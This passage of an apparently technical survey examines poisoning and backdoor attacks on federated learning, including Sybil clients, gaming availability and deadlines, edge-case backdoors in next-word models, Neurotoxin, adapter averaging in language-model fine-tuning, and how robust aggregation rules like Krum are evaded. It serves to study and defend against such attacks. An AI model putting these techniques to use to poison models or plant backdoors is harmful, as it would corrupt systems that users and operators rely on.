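| 2 | 1 | 38% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3 | 78% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 8 | 100% | 0.92 |

Accuracy was highest when the attackers were always present, so their chance of selection cannot explain the trend. One likely reason is that the server averaged eight models instead of one, which gave it more data to learn from in each round. The filter also works better with larger cohorts. When the server draws two clients out of ten, each has only a 20% chance of having been in the previous round, so the filter usually has no recent model to predict from. Both clients are compromised in one round out of 45, which leaves the filter no honest model to keep. The test changed all of these things at once and had no attack-free run at each cohort size for comparison. It does not contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues' result, and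 it is weak evidence about how cohort size affects an attacker.

### The assumption that attackers join every round

Many poisoning studies ignore sampling and place a fixed number of attackers in every cohort. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that this greatly exaggerates what attackers can do. In their example, the server draws ten of 100 clients per round. They calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have at least four clients in the cohort 99% of the time. This figure comes from the binomial distribution, which assumes sampling with replacement. A server would sample without replacement, which lowers the number to 69.

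Their other example is less convincing. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular client in five particular rounds. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients has at least one in the cohort 67% of the time, and has at least one in every round of a given five-round run 13% of the time. Many attacks also do not need consecutive rounds.

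A fixed schedule is reasonable if it gives attackers as many appearances as random sampling would on average, as Sun and colleagues' schedule did. If an attacker controls 0.01% of the clients, placing one of the attacker's clients in every cohort of 50 gives them 200 times as many appearances as random sampling would.

Random sampling does not make an experiment realistic if the attacker controls a large share of the clients. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical research set-up with a random cohort in each round and a fixed set of compromised clients. In its main comparison of defences, 20% of the clients are compromised. At that level, a cohort of 30 would contain no attackers in only about one round in 800. Whatever the sampling method, readers of an attack paper can multiply the compromised share of clients ($\alpha$) by the cohort size ($m$) to get the average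 number of attackers per round.

In their main experiments, Gabrielli and colleagues instead have all 100 clients take part in every round, and the attacker takes over a new random set of them each time. They reason that a real device can be compromised at any point. The number of attackers per round is the same as with a fixed set, but after 50 rounds with 20 attackers each, practically every client will have been malicious in some rounds and honest in others. This would make it much harder for a defence to learn which clients to distrust than if the set of attackers were fixed.

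Shejwalkar and colleagues report that earlier work on untargeted attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. That assumption is correct for federations of institutions, such as banks, but it is a mistake to apply the results to phones.

### What breaks random sampling

All of these calculations take $\alpha$ as given and assume that every client is equally likely to be picked. Attackers can undermine both assumptions.

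The easiest way to raise $\alpha$ may be to create fake clients, which are programs that register with the server and follow its protocol but have no real users behind them. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. If a federation has a million honest clients, an attacker needs about 100 fakes to reach 0.01% and about 111,000 to reach 10%. Gabrielli and colleagues allow their attacker to add fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep them out, and argue that a company that cannot stop someone from running millions of fake accounts should fix that before it deploys federated learning. Which assumption is right depends on what registration requires. If the server checks that each client is a genuine phone running the genuine app, as Google's does, the attacker needs another phone, or access to one, for every extra client. If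 registration requires only an email address, the attacker may be able to raise $\alpha$ as high as they want.

Attackers can also make their clients available more often than honest ones. Since phones join only while idle and charging, an attacker can keep one plugged in all day or have its software report that it is. Suppose compromised clients are available a fraction $a_c$ of the time and honest ones a fraction $a_h$. Among the clients that the server can choose from, the compromised share is then

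$$\alpha'=\frac{\alpha a_c}{\alpha a_c+(1-\alpha)a_h}.$$

If honest phones are available a tenth of the time and the attacker's are always available, an attacker with 0.01% of all phones has 0.1% of the phones available for sampling. With cohorts of 50, the attacker's phones get into one round in 20, instead of the one in 200 expected if all phones were equally available. An attacker with 1% of all phones has 9.2% of those available.

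The server could require clients to wait before they take part again, but in cross-device federations it generally cannot tell one phone from another. Each phone therefore has to enforce its own wait, and a compromised phone can skip it.

Deadlines favour fast clients in the same way. Chen and colleagues point out that rounds have a fixed length and that slow clients miss the deadline. If half of the honest clients are too slow and none of the attacker's are, a small $\alpha$ roughly doubles. Servers that invite 130% of the clients they need, as Google's does, add a smaller bias if they close the round once enough have reported. An attacker who always reports early can then raise their share by a factor of up to 1.3. Deadlines can also work against attackers, because some attacks need a lot of extra computation and others need the honest clients' updates as input. Even an attacker who could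 get those updates would have to wait for the slowest.

Some selection schemes favour clients with high loss, because training on their data can improve the model most. If clients report their own loss, a compromised client can report a very high value, and the server has no data with which to check it. Suppose the server requests the loss from 500 random clients and selects the 50 with the highest values. An attacker who exaggerates the loss then has a client selected whenever one of their clients is among the 500. At $\alpha=0.01\%$ this happens in about one round in 20, as often as with a cohort of 500, but each selected client has a weight of 1/50 instead of 1/500. The limit on the attacker's average contribution under clipping therefore rises tenfold, from $\alpha S$ to $10\alpha S$.

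### Training without a random draw

Asynchronous training has no cohort. In the buffered version, also called semi-asynchronous, clients train at their own pace and upload their updates when they finish. The server collects the updates in a buffer and merges them when the buffer is full or a set time has passed. This avoids waiting for slow devices, but makes participation depend on how fast each client is.

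*PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, describes an attack on this kind of training. The attacker has powerful hardware and can produce a malicious model faster than the quickest honest client can train an ordinary one, so every compromised client can contribute to every merge. Servers also commonly give staler updates less weight, where staleness is the number of rounds between the global model an update started from and the merge that includes it. The attacker's updates always have a staleness of 1, the lowest possible, so they keep their full weight.

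Suppose that ten of 1,000 clients are compromised, and that honest clients need ten rounds to finish while compromised ones need one. Each merge then includes ten malicious updates and, on average, 99 honest ones, so 1% of the clients send 9.2% of the updates. If the server also divides each update's weight by its staleness, the honest updates count for 9.9 in total and the malicious ones for 10, which gives the attacker about half the weight. With clipping at $S$, the attacker's contribution to the average could then reach about $S/2$ in every round, compared with an average of at most $0.01S$ under random sampling. In practice some honest clients are fast too, which would lower the attacker's share.

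Pang and colleagues also point out that honest clients in a buffer started from different versions of the model, so their updates differ more from one another than in an ordinary round, and a malicious update is harder to spot. In their test with 60 clients, the attacker controlled the slowest 20%. Two simple attacks did more damage under buffered training than when the server merged each update as soon as it arrived, because slow clients have more influence in a buffer.

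This complicates the argument against assuming that attackers join every round. Chen and colleagues base that argument on random selection, but they also describe asynchronous training across devices as widely deployed. If a server merges updates as they arrive, it is realistic to assume that a few fast attackers participate constantly. Limiting how often each client can contribute would reduce such attackers' influence. In the example above, a limit of one update every ten rounds would cut the attacker's weight from 50% to 9%. The weight would not fall to 1%, because the attacker's updates would still be fresher than everyone else's.

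## What training on the device hides from the server

When a compromised client gets into the cohort, the server can judge it only by its update. The server can't check that update by rerunning the client's training because it lacks the data. Remote attestation checks the training program but not the training examples. The server could train on a small dataset of its own and compare the results, but that would show only what a typical client might send. With non-IID data, many honest clients are far from typical, and local training can push their updates further apart.

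### How honest updates drift apart

Suppose a model predicts $y=wx$ and two clients hold equally many examples. All of client 1's examples have $x=1$ and $y=6$, so its best value for $w$ is 6. All of client 2's have $x=2$ and $y=22$, so its best value is 11. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the clients' gradients are $w-6$ and $4(w-11)$, and the best value for the pooled data is 10. In the table, both clients start at $w_t=10$, with a learning rate of 0.2 and each client's whole dataset as one batch. The last column gives the value the global model settles at after many such rounds.

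| Local passes $E$ | Client 1's update | Client 2's update | Average update | Model settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | +0.80 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 2 | −1.44 | +0.96 | −0.24 | 9.64 |
| 5 | −2.69 | +1.00 | −0.84 | 8.99 |
| 20 | −3.95 | +1.00 | −1.48 | 8.51 |

With one pass, the updates cancel and the model stays at its best value, 10, but with more passes each client moves toward its own optimum. Client 2 gets there almost at once because its loss is steeper, while client 1 keeps moving, so averaging moves the model away from 10. Researchers call this client drift.

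Drift also makes an attacker's update harder to detect. An update of −3.95 would be about five times as long as either honest one at $E=1$, but at $E=20$ it is exactly what client 1 sends. In a network with millions of parameters, honest updates can also point in many different directions. Their lengths depend on how much data each client has, because a larger dataset means more steps per pass. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) found that, in a simulated federation, clients with more photographs generally moved further from the global model.

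More local steps do not always help the attacker, though. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analysed a version of FedAvg in which the server replaces the average with a rule designed to resist outliers. If each honest client takes $\tau$ local steps, and the rule tolerates a share $\beta$ of compromised clients in the cohort, their bound on the lasting error that attackers cause is, for the best such rules, proportional to

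$$\beta\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau}+\zeta^2\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much gradients vary between examples on the same client, and $\zeta^2$ measures how much the clients' average gradients differ. An update from many steps averages over many examples, so it contains less random noise for an attacker to exploit. If $\sigma^2=10$ and $\zeta^2=1$, going from 5 steps to 35 lowers the bracket from 3 to about 1.3. The bracket cannot fall below $\zeta^2$, because extra steps do not make the clients' data more alike.

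This result requires a learning rate that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\tau$, so that each client's model moves about the same distance however many local steps it takes. The updates in the table above grow because the learning rate there is fixed. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments with 150 clients, 15 or 30 of them compromised, increasing the number of local steps from 5 to 35 while reducing the learning rate improved accuracy under the stronger attacks.

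### What false data can do

An attacker who can only poison data has to use the normal training program to produce the update. The learning rate and the number of steps limit the size of that update, which makes data poisoning much weaker per client than model poisoning. But data poisoning is easier to spread across many clients, because the attacker doesn't have to break into each device.

An attacker can still gain influence by filling a device with false examples, which the software will count correctly. Ten times as many examples produce ten times as many local steps and, in a large cohort, nearly ten times the aggregation weight, unless the server caps the count.

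Attackers can also choose their false examples carefully. Raj P V and colleagues describe a label-flipping attack that compares the average internal features of each class and swaps labels between the two closest classes, which are the easiest to confuse. If the labels are certified, the attacker can instead alter the examples slightly and leave the labels correct, although according to the survey this is unfeasible on non-IID data.

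The order in which a client trains on its batches also affects how well a backdoor attack works. *Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021) compared attacks that spread poisoned examples evenly over a client's ten batches with attacks that concentrated them in the first, middle or last five. Putting them in the last five worked best, because no clean batches followed to overwrite the backdoor. Poisoning only the final batch worked about as well with 80% fewer poisoned examples. Local training gives the attacker this advantage, since a client that takes only one step has no sequence of batches to exploit. However, the attacker needs some control over the order in which the program reads the data.

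### Backdoors on rare inputs

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that data poisoning needed far more clients than scaled updates did. Wang and colleagues argued that poisoning can work with few clients if the attacker picks inputs that honest clients rarely have. They call these inputs edge cases and define them as inputs whose probability under the normal data distribution is above zero but below some small $p$. Inputs with zero probability would be easier to detect.

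A rough count shows why a backdoor is easier to plant on rare inputs. Suppose the server draws 30 clients per round and the attacker takes part in every tenth round, so that one update in 300 trains the model toward the wrong label. If one honest client in ten has similar inputs with the right label, correct updates outnumber false ones by about 30 to 1. If only one in 3,000 does, false updates outnumber correct ones by about 10 to 1. Averaging still dilutes each false update, but little honest training counteracts it, so the backdoor can build up over several of the attacker's appearances.

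Wang and colleagues tested this on five tasks:

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rare input | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan dress | An unrelated class |
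| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | 100 (10 in the appendix) | Sentences about Athens | A disparaging word |

All five models had some training before the attack; the CIFAR-10 model started at 78% accuracy. The attacker mixed rare inputs with ordinary ones. For the planes, they used 196 photographs and rotated copies, 784 images in total. For the digits, they used 66 sevens from church records and 100 ordinary digits. The backdoors worked when the attacker controlled 0.5% to 1% of clients. Less frequent attacks took longer but still succeeded if training ran long enough.

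Wang and colleagues' handwriting test closely resembles an earlier one by Sun and colleagues. In the earlier test, a clipping bound of 3 largely stopped a backdoor on ordinary 7s, even with an attacker in every round. Wang and colleagues used a stricter bound of 2 and put an attacker in only one round out of ten, but a model poisoner who kept the local model within 1.5 of the global one still got past the defence. More generally, clipping slowed data poisoning without stopping it.

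These inputs are rare partly because of how the experiments were built. CIFAR-10 has no Southwest planes, but a real federation of phones would include many people who photograph them. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this by giving honest clients some of the edge examples with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as honest clients held a larger share of the examples, though it was still fairly strong when they held half. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such backdoors would not affect many users. The backdoors would mainly harm small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting.

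Backdoors were also easier to plant in a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network and harder to plant in a thinner one. Shrinking the model is therefore a possible defence, but smaller models were worse at their normal task.

### The link to adversarial examples

Wang and colleagues also proved a connection between backdoors and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. If an attacker can find an alteration that makes the current model call a plane a truck, they can change the weights of a single layer so that the model makes the same mistake on the unaltered picture.

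Let $W$ be the weights of that layer, $h(x)$ the signal that reaches it from input $x$, and $\tilde x$ the altered version of $x$. The attacker looks for a change $\Delta$ to the weights with

$$\Delta\,h(x)=0\ \text{ for ordinary inputs},\qquad \Delta\,h(x)=W\big(h(\tilde x)-h(x)\big)\ \text{ for targeted inputs}.$$

The layer then treats ordinary inputs as before, but its output for a targeted picture is the one that the altered picture used to produce. Since the later layers have not changed, the model answers "truck". If the signals $h(x)$ of all the inputs are linearly independent, a solution exists, and the smallest one satisfies

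$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt N}{\rho},$$

where $N$ is the number of targeted inputs, $\varepsilon$ bounds the size of the alterations, and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of signals. A model that small alterations can fool may therefore have a backdoored version close by, which is what an attacker facing norm clipping needs. There is also a lower bound, which grows as targeted and ordinary inputs become more alike. This fits the use of unusual inputs, because a change to the weights cannot easily affect one input and spare another that produces nearly the same signal.

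Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. But the theorem requires the signals to be linearly independent, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, but the fully connected layers of their network have only 512 inputs. Backdoors may well exist without this condition, since an attacker can tolerate a few errors on ordinary inputs, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments. The theorem also does not show that federated training would reach the backdoored weights.

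### Why backdoors fade

After the attacker leaves, honest clients keep training, and their updates gradually overwrite the weights that hold the backdoor. The speed depends on how much honest data affects those weights. If each round undoes 10% of what remains of the attacker's change, about half of the change is gone after seven rounds. At 1% per round, removing half takes about 69 rounds. A change to weights that honest training never updates is permanent.

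The *Neurotoxin* attack (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) puts the backdoor into parameters that change little during training, which requires changing one line of existing attacks. Across ten language and image tasks, this could double the life of the best earlier backdoors. For the earlier attacker with 0.01% of the clients, doubling a backdoor's life from 50 rounds to 100 raises the chance that it is still present at release from 22% to 39%.

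Backdoors triggered by rare inputs can also last without any special technique. Honest clients seldom update the embedding of a rare word, which may be why backdoors last so long in next-word models.

How much a backdoor fades also depends on how soon the attacker returns. Zawad and colleagues made clients wait before the server could pick them again. The backdoor worked on 87% of triggered handwriting samples with a 10-round wait and on 16% with a 20-round wait. The longer wait may not explain the whole drop, because 20 rounds of 17 different clients would require 340 clients, and the paper lists only 179 for this task. Either the cohorts shrank or the set-up differed from the one described.

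### FedAvg and FedSGD under attack

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, found that untargeted attacks did less damage under FedAvg than under FedSGD, even though each FedSGD client takes only one step and so has less local training in which to hide an attack. They used model poisoning with 20% of clients compromised and a server that aggregated with a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. On MNIST digits, the attack lowered FedAvg's accuracy after 50 rounds from 98.7% to 96.7%. In an earlier paper by other researchers, who trained with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, the same attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues concluded that faster convergence gives attackers less time to do damage.

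The comparison between FedAvg and FedSGD is uneven because FedAvg was tuned for high accuracy, while FedSGD was set up to match results in earlier papers, one of which used a very low learning rate. Better tuning may explain part of FedAvg's advantage. Fast convergence did not help much on harder tasks. Under attack, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 82% to 65% on handwritten characters and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10.

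Their argument is more convincing for attackers who are rarely sampled. An attacker controlling 0.01% of the clients in McMahan and colleagues' social-network trial would have been sampled 0.7 times on average over the 35 rounds that FedAvg needed, compared with 16 times over FedSGD's 820 rounds. But if a backdoor did get in, there would be fewer rounds with only honest clients to weaken it before release.

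FedAvg's speed advantage also shrinks when clients' data differ. *FedEval* (2020), a benchmark of federated algorithms, found that non-IID data noticeably lowered FedAvg's accuracy but barely affected FedSGD's. In McMahan and colleagues' test with two digits per client, one FedAvg setting needed about twice as many rounds as FedSGD. By this argument, that setting would have given attackers more time.

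### Whether differences between clients help the attacker

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) states that non-IID data makes poisoning more dangerous because attackers can exploit skewed local updates. The experiments support this for some attacks and contradict it for others.

The clearest support comes from *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a longer study by the same group. It divided Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, among 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, and again used a trimmed mean. Making the clients' data less alike lowered accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack, but from 80% to 59% with one. A stronger attack reduced it to 51%. When honest updates are widely spread, a malicious one can do more damage without standing out.

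Zawad and colleagues found that ordinary backdoor attacks became less successful, and less predictable, as the number of classes per client fell. They think each client's model fits its own few classes so closely that the features of those classes overwhelm the backdoor. The attackers controlled half of the clients in each round, which made them far stronger than most real attackers would be. Poisoning the last batch restored much of the attacks' success, especially when clients' data differed most. Attacks also worked better when the attacker's mix of classes resembled that of the whole federation.

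The two results are compatible. A trimmed mean relies on honest clients sending similar updates, so it works less well when they don't. The backdoor attackers faced no filter, and the variety of honest data mostly hindered them. But when Zawad and colleagues compared clients' final-layer weights with the previous global model, honest clients with unusual data sometimes looked more suspicious than the attackers. Non-IID data can therefore make a backdoor harder both to plant and to detect.

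### Fine-tuning a language model

A federation can also start from a trained language model and adapt it to its clients' data. To save computation, clients often keep the original weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. A common kind changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W+BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, each client trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

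The adapter's small size does not prevent model replacement. If the server averages the $B$s and the $A$s separately, a client with 1% of the weight can multiply its changes to both by 100 and replace them. Averaging the two parts separately also creates a further source of error. The server ends up with

$$\Big(\sum_j p_jB_j\Big)\Big(\sum_k p_kA_k\Big)=\sum_j\sum_k p_jp_k\,B_jA_k,$$

which mixes each client's $B$ with every other client's $A$. This generally differs from the average of the clients' own products $B_kA_k$, even if everyone is honest. An unscaled malicious product $B_aA_a$ gets a weight of only $p_a^2$, or 0.01% for a client with 1% of the weight, although the attacker also has some influence through the mixed terms. A server that multiplies out each client's product before averaging avoids the mixing, but then the malicious product gets its full 1%.

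## Aggregation rules that discard outlying updates

Norm clipping limits an update's length but not its direction, and the server still averages every update it receives. As another defence, the server can replace the average with a rule that ignores updates far from the rest. Statisticians have long used medians in this way, and researchers have adapted the idea to updates with millions of parameters. All these rules require the server to see each client's update separately.

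### The rules

Suppose a cohort has $m$ equally weighted clients, at most $q$ of them compromised, and write $\Delta_{k,j}$ for entry $j$ of client $k$'s update. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter:

$$g_j=\operatorname{median}(\Delta_{1,j},\dots,\Delta_{m,j}).$$

The trimmed mean drops the $q$ highest and $q$ lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. If $U_j$ is the set of clients whose values remain, then

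$$g_j=\frac{1}{m-2q}\sum_{k\in U_j}\Delta_{k,j}.$$

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole updates. Each update gets a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $m-q-2$ nearest neighbours $N_k$:

$$s(k)=\sum_{l\in N_k}\lVert\Delta_k-\Delta_l\rVert^2.$$

Krum uses the update with the lowest score and discards the others. Blanchard and colleagues count only near neighbours in the score because two attackers could otherwise cooperate. One would send a huge update that moves the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other would send that average, which has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, usually $m-q$ of them. Bulyan, a later rule, uses Krum to select candidates and then applies a kind of trimmed mean to them.

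The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the updates:

$$g=\arg\min_v\sum_k p_k\lVert v-\Delta_k\rVert.$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the clients' updates. Using squared distances would give the ordinary weighted average, but without the squares, an update's influence doesn't grow with its distance from the result. The geometric median has no closed formula, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) approximates it with a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm. The server starts from a guess, averages the updates with each weight divided by the update's distance from the guess, and repeats with the result as the new guess. A few repetitions can be enough, and *FedSECA* (2024) uses three in its experiments.

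### Seven updates

Suppose updates are single numbers and six honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, which average 4. The client that sends 9 has unusual data. The table shows what each rule produces for three updates from a seventh client, with $q=1$ and Multi-Krum averaging six updates. For single numbers, the geometric median is the same as the median.

| Seventh update | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Multi-Krum |
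|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 4.0 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 (attack) | 146.3 | 4 | 4.6 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 1 (attack) | 3.6 | 3 | 3.0 | 2 | 2.7 |

An update of 1,000 greatly distorts the mean but barely changes the results of the other rules. Multi-Krum discards it and recovers the honest average exactly. When the attacker instead sends 1, the same value as one honest client, the mean is closer to the honest average of 4 than any of the robust results. Krum selects 2 because the attacker has added another low value. Multi-Krum discards the honest 9 and keeps the attacker's update.

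### How many attackers a rule can tolerate

The median needs an honest majority in the cohort. Krum needs $m>2q+2$ and Bulyan needs $m\geq4q+3$, so in a cohort of 30, Krum can tolerate at most 13 attackers and Bulyan at most 6. The server must also choose $q$ in advance for the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan.

Random sampling makes it difficult to choose $q$, the number of values trimmed from each end. If 10% of a large federation is compromised, a cohort of 30 contains three attackers on average, but more than three in about 35% of rounds. With $q=3$, a fourth attacker's extreme value can enter the mean with a weight of 1/24, and its size is unlimited unless the server also clips updates. Setting $q=13$ would make such rounds extremely rare, but would leave only four values per parameter to average. Bulyan tolerates at most six attackers in a cohort of 30, and about one round in 39 would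 have more. The median does not require choosing $q$ and works with up to 14 attackers in 30.

Federations of hospitals have too few clients for some of these rules to work. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight rules on real medical data from federations of four and six institutions. With four hospitals, Krum and Bulyan cannot tolerate one attacker, and the trimmed mean is identical to the median, because dropping the highest and lowest values leaves the middle two, whose average is the median. With six, Krum can tolerate one attacker but not two, and Bulyan still cannot tolerate any.

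Weighting centres by how much data they hold can also let one centre determine the result. In Malkani's set of skin-lesion images, one centre holds 53.4% of the training data, so it alone determines the weighted median and the weighted geometric median, even when every centre is honest. When that centre attacked, the attack itself reduced the accuracy of rules that used its weight in this way by 16 to 25 percentage points.

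### When honest clients differ

The original guarantees also assume that honest updates resemble one another. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum requires honest clients to draw their data from the same distribution. The true gradient must also be longer than $\eta$ times the typical distance between it and an honest client's gradient, where $\eta$ depends on $m$ and $q$. For 30 clients and $q=3$, their formula gives $\eta\approx9$. Gradients shrink as a model improves, so this condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that the model reaches a region where the gradient is small.

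Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, made the same assumption about the data when they analysed the median and trimmed mean. If each client holds $N$ examples and a share $\beta$ of clients is compromised, the trimmed mean's error for strongly convex losses is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{Nm}}.$$

The first term is the error the attackers contribute, and the second is the ordinary error from limited data. No algorithm can achieve a better rate on such data. The two terms are equal when ten of 100 clients are compromised.

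This guarantee is weaker than it looks. Fang, Cao and colleagues pointed out in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) that the notation hides constants, so an error 100 times as large would have the same rate. The rate also omits the number of parameters $d$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that the error of both rules can be $\sqrt d$ times the best achievable under weaker assumptions about the gradients. For a keyboard model with 1.4 million parameters, that factor is nearly 1,200.

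The rules can fail even without an attacker if clients hold different kinds of data. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give the example of an odd number of clients, where just over half send +1 and the rest send −1. The average is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1. Larger batches do not help, because they reduce random noise but not the differences between clients.

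They then trained digit classifiers on non-IID data. In the first test, all 20 clients were honest, but some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, the digits were balanced and five of 25 clients carried out a "mimic" attack, all copying one honest client. The server cannot filter out these copies because they are identical to a genuine update. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

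| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Even without an attack, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned mainly the most common digits. Under the mimic attack, plain averaging did better than every robust rule.

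Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups (pairs, in this test), and applies the robust rule to the group averages, which differ less than individual updates do. But one attacker contaminates a whole group, so five attackers among 25 clients (20%) can contaminate five of the 13 groups (38%).

Centered clipping did well even without buckets. It starts from a reference point $v$, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each client can pull the result away from it:

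$$g=v+\frac1m\sum_k(\Delta_k-v)\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_k-v\rVert}\right).$$

With $v=0$ this is ordinary norm clipping. The rule shortens unusual clients' contributions without discarding them, so these clients keep some influence, but the operator must choose a suitable radius $\tau$.

### An error that no rule can avoid

Suppose nine of ten clients send the number 0 and the tenth sends 9. If the 9 comes from an attacker, the honest clients' average is 0. If it comes from an honest client with unusual data, and an attacker sent one of the zeros, the honest clients' average is 1. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any estimate of that average is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

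Karimireddy and colleagues used this kind of argument to prove that some error is unavoidable, and Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a more exact bound. Let $H$ be the set of honest clients and $F_H$ their average loss. The proof assumes that

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}\lVert\nabla F_k(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2 .$$

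$G$ limits how much honest clients disagree at the model that is best for them together, and $B$ limits how quickly the disagreement grows away from it. For strongly convex losses with curvature at least $\mu$, no algorithm can guarantee a loss closer to the minimum than

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{q}{m-(2+B^2)q}\,G^2 .$$

If each client's loss in the example is half the squared distance from its number, then $\mu=1$, $B=0$ and $G^2=8$. The bound is therefore 0.125, which equals the extra loss from an error of 0.5.

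The theorem also lowers the maximum share of attackers that any algorithm can tolerate from one half to $1/(2+B^2)$, which is a third of the clients if $B^2=1$ and a tenth if $B^2=8$. More training rounds do not help, because they do not show which clients are honest.

Training can avoid the lasting error if one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. All honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same point, $G$ is zero, and attackers become easier to spot as training proceeds. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks can often fit the data this well. This is less plausible for a phone keyboard, since two people may continue the same phrase differently and one shared model cannot predict both continuations with certainty.

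Rules also differ in how close they come to the best possible result. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a robustness coefficient as the worst-case ratio between a rule's squared error and the variance of the honest updates. No rule can have a coefficient below $q/(m-2q)$, which is 0.125 for $m=30$ clients and $q=3$ attackers. In the same setting, their bounds place Multi-Krum between 0.5 and 2.6 and Krum between 1.1 and 6.6. Krum's coefficient stays close to 1 or above even with very few attackers, because Krum selects a single client's update, which is a poor estimate of the average. They also give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust when the server scores the updates only once, which Blanchard and colleagues had left as an open question in 2017.

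### Attacks within the honest spread

A rule that discards outliers has to accept updates that look like honest ones. An attacker can therefore send an update that is within the normal range but shifted in a harmful direction. Honest deviations are largely random and tend to cancel, but attackers can all shift the same way in every round, so their small shifts accumulate.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that malicious updates kept within the spread of the honest ones defeated the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. With 20% of the machines compromised, their attack halved the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model. The attacker did not need to know the honest updates, because in their setting all machines had similar data and the attacker could estimate the spread from the compromised machines.

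When a model has many parameters, Krum can select a malicious update that differs slightly from the average in every parameter. Suppose each of $d$ parameters varies independently among honest clients with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two honest updates are then typically $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart, while an update that differs from the average by $z\sigma$ in every parameter is only $\sigma\sqrt{(1+z^2)d}$ from a typical honest one. If $z$ is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum is likely to select it.

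How far such an attack can shift the parameters depends on the attacker's share of the cohort. Baruch and colleagues calculate that attackers with 24 of 50 machines can shift each parameter by 1.75 standard deviations and still control the median. The shift falls to 0.47 standard deviations with ten of 50 machines and 0.17 with three of 30. For a single attacker in Malkani's federations, it is exactly zero, so the attack has no effect.

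Fang and colleagues tailored their attacks to particular rules. In each round, the compromised clients choose updates that push the aggregate as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have moved. For a digit classifier trained with Krum, the attack raised the error rate from 11% to 75%. As a defense, they also tried rejecting updates that increased the loss on a validation set, which worked against some of the attacks but not others.

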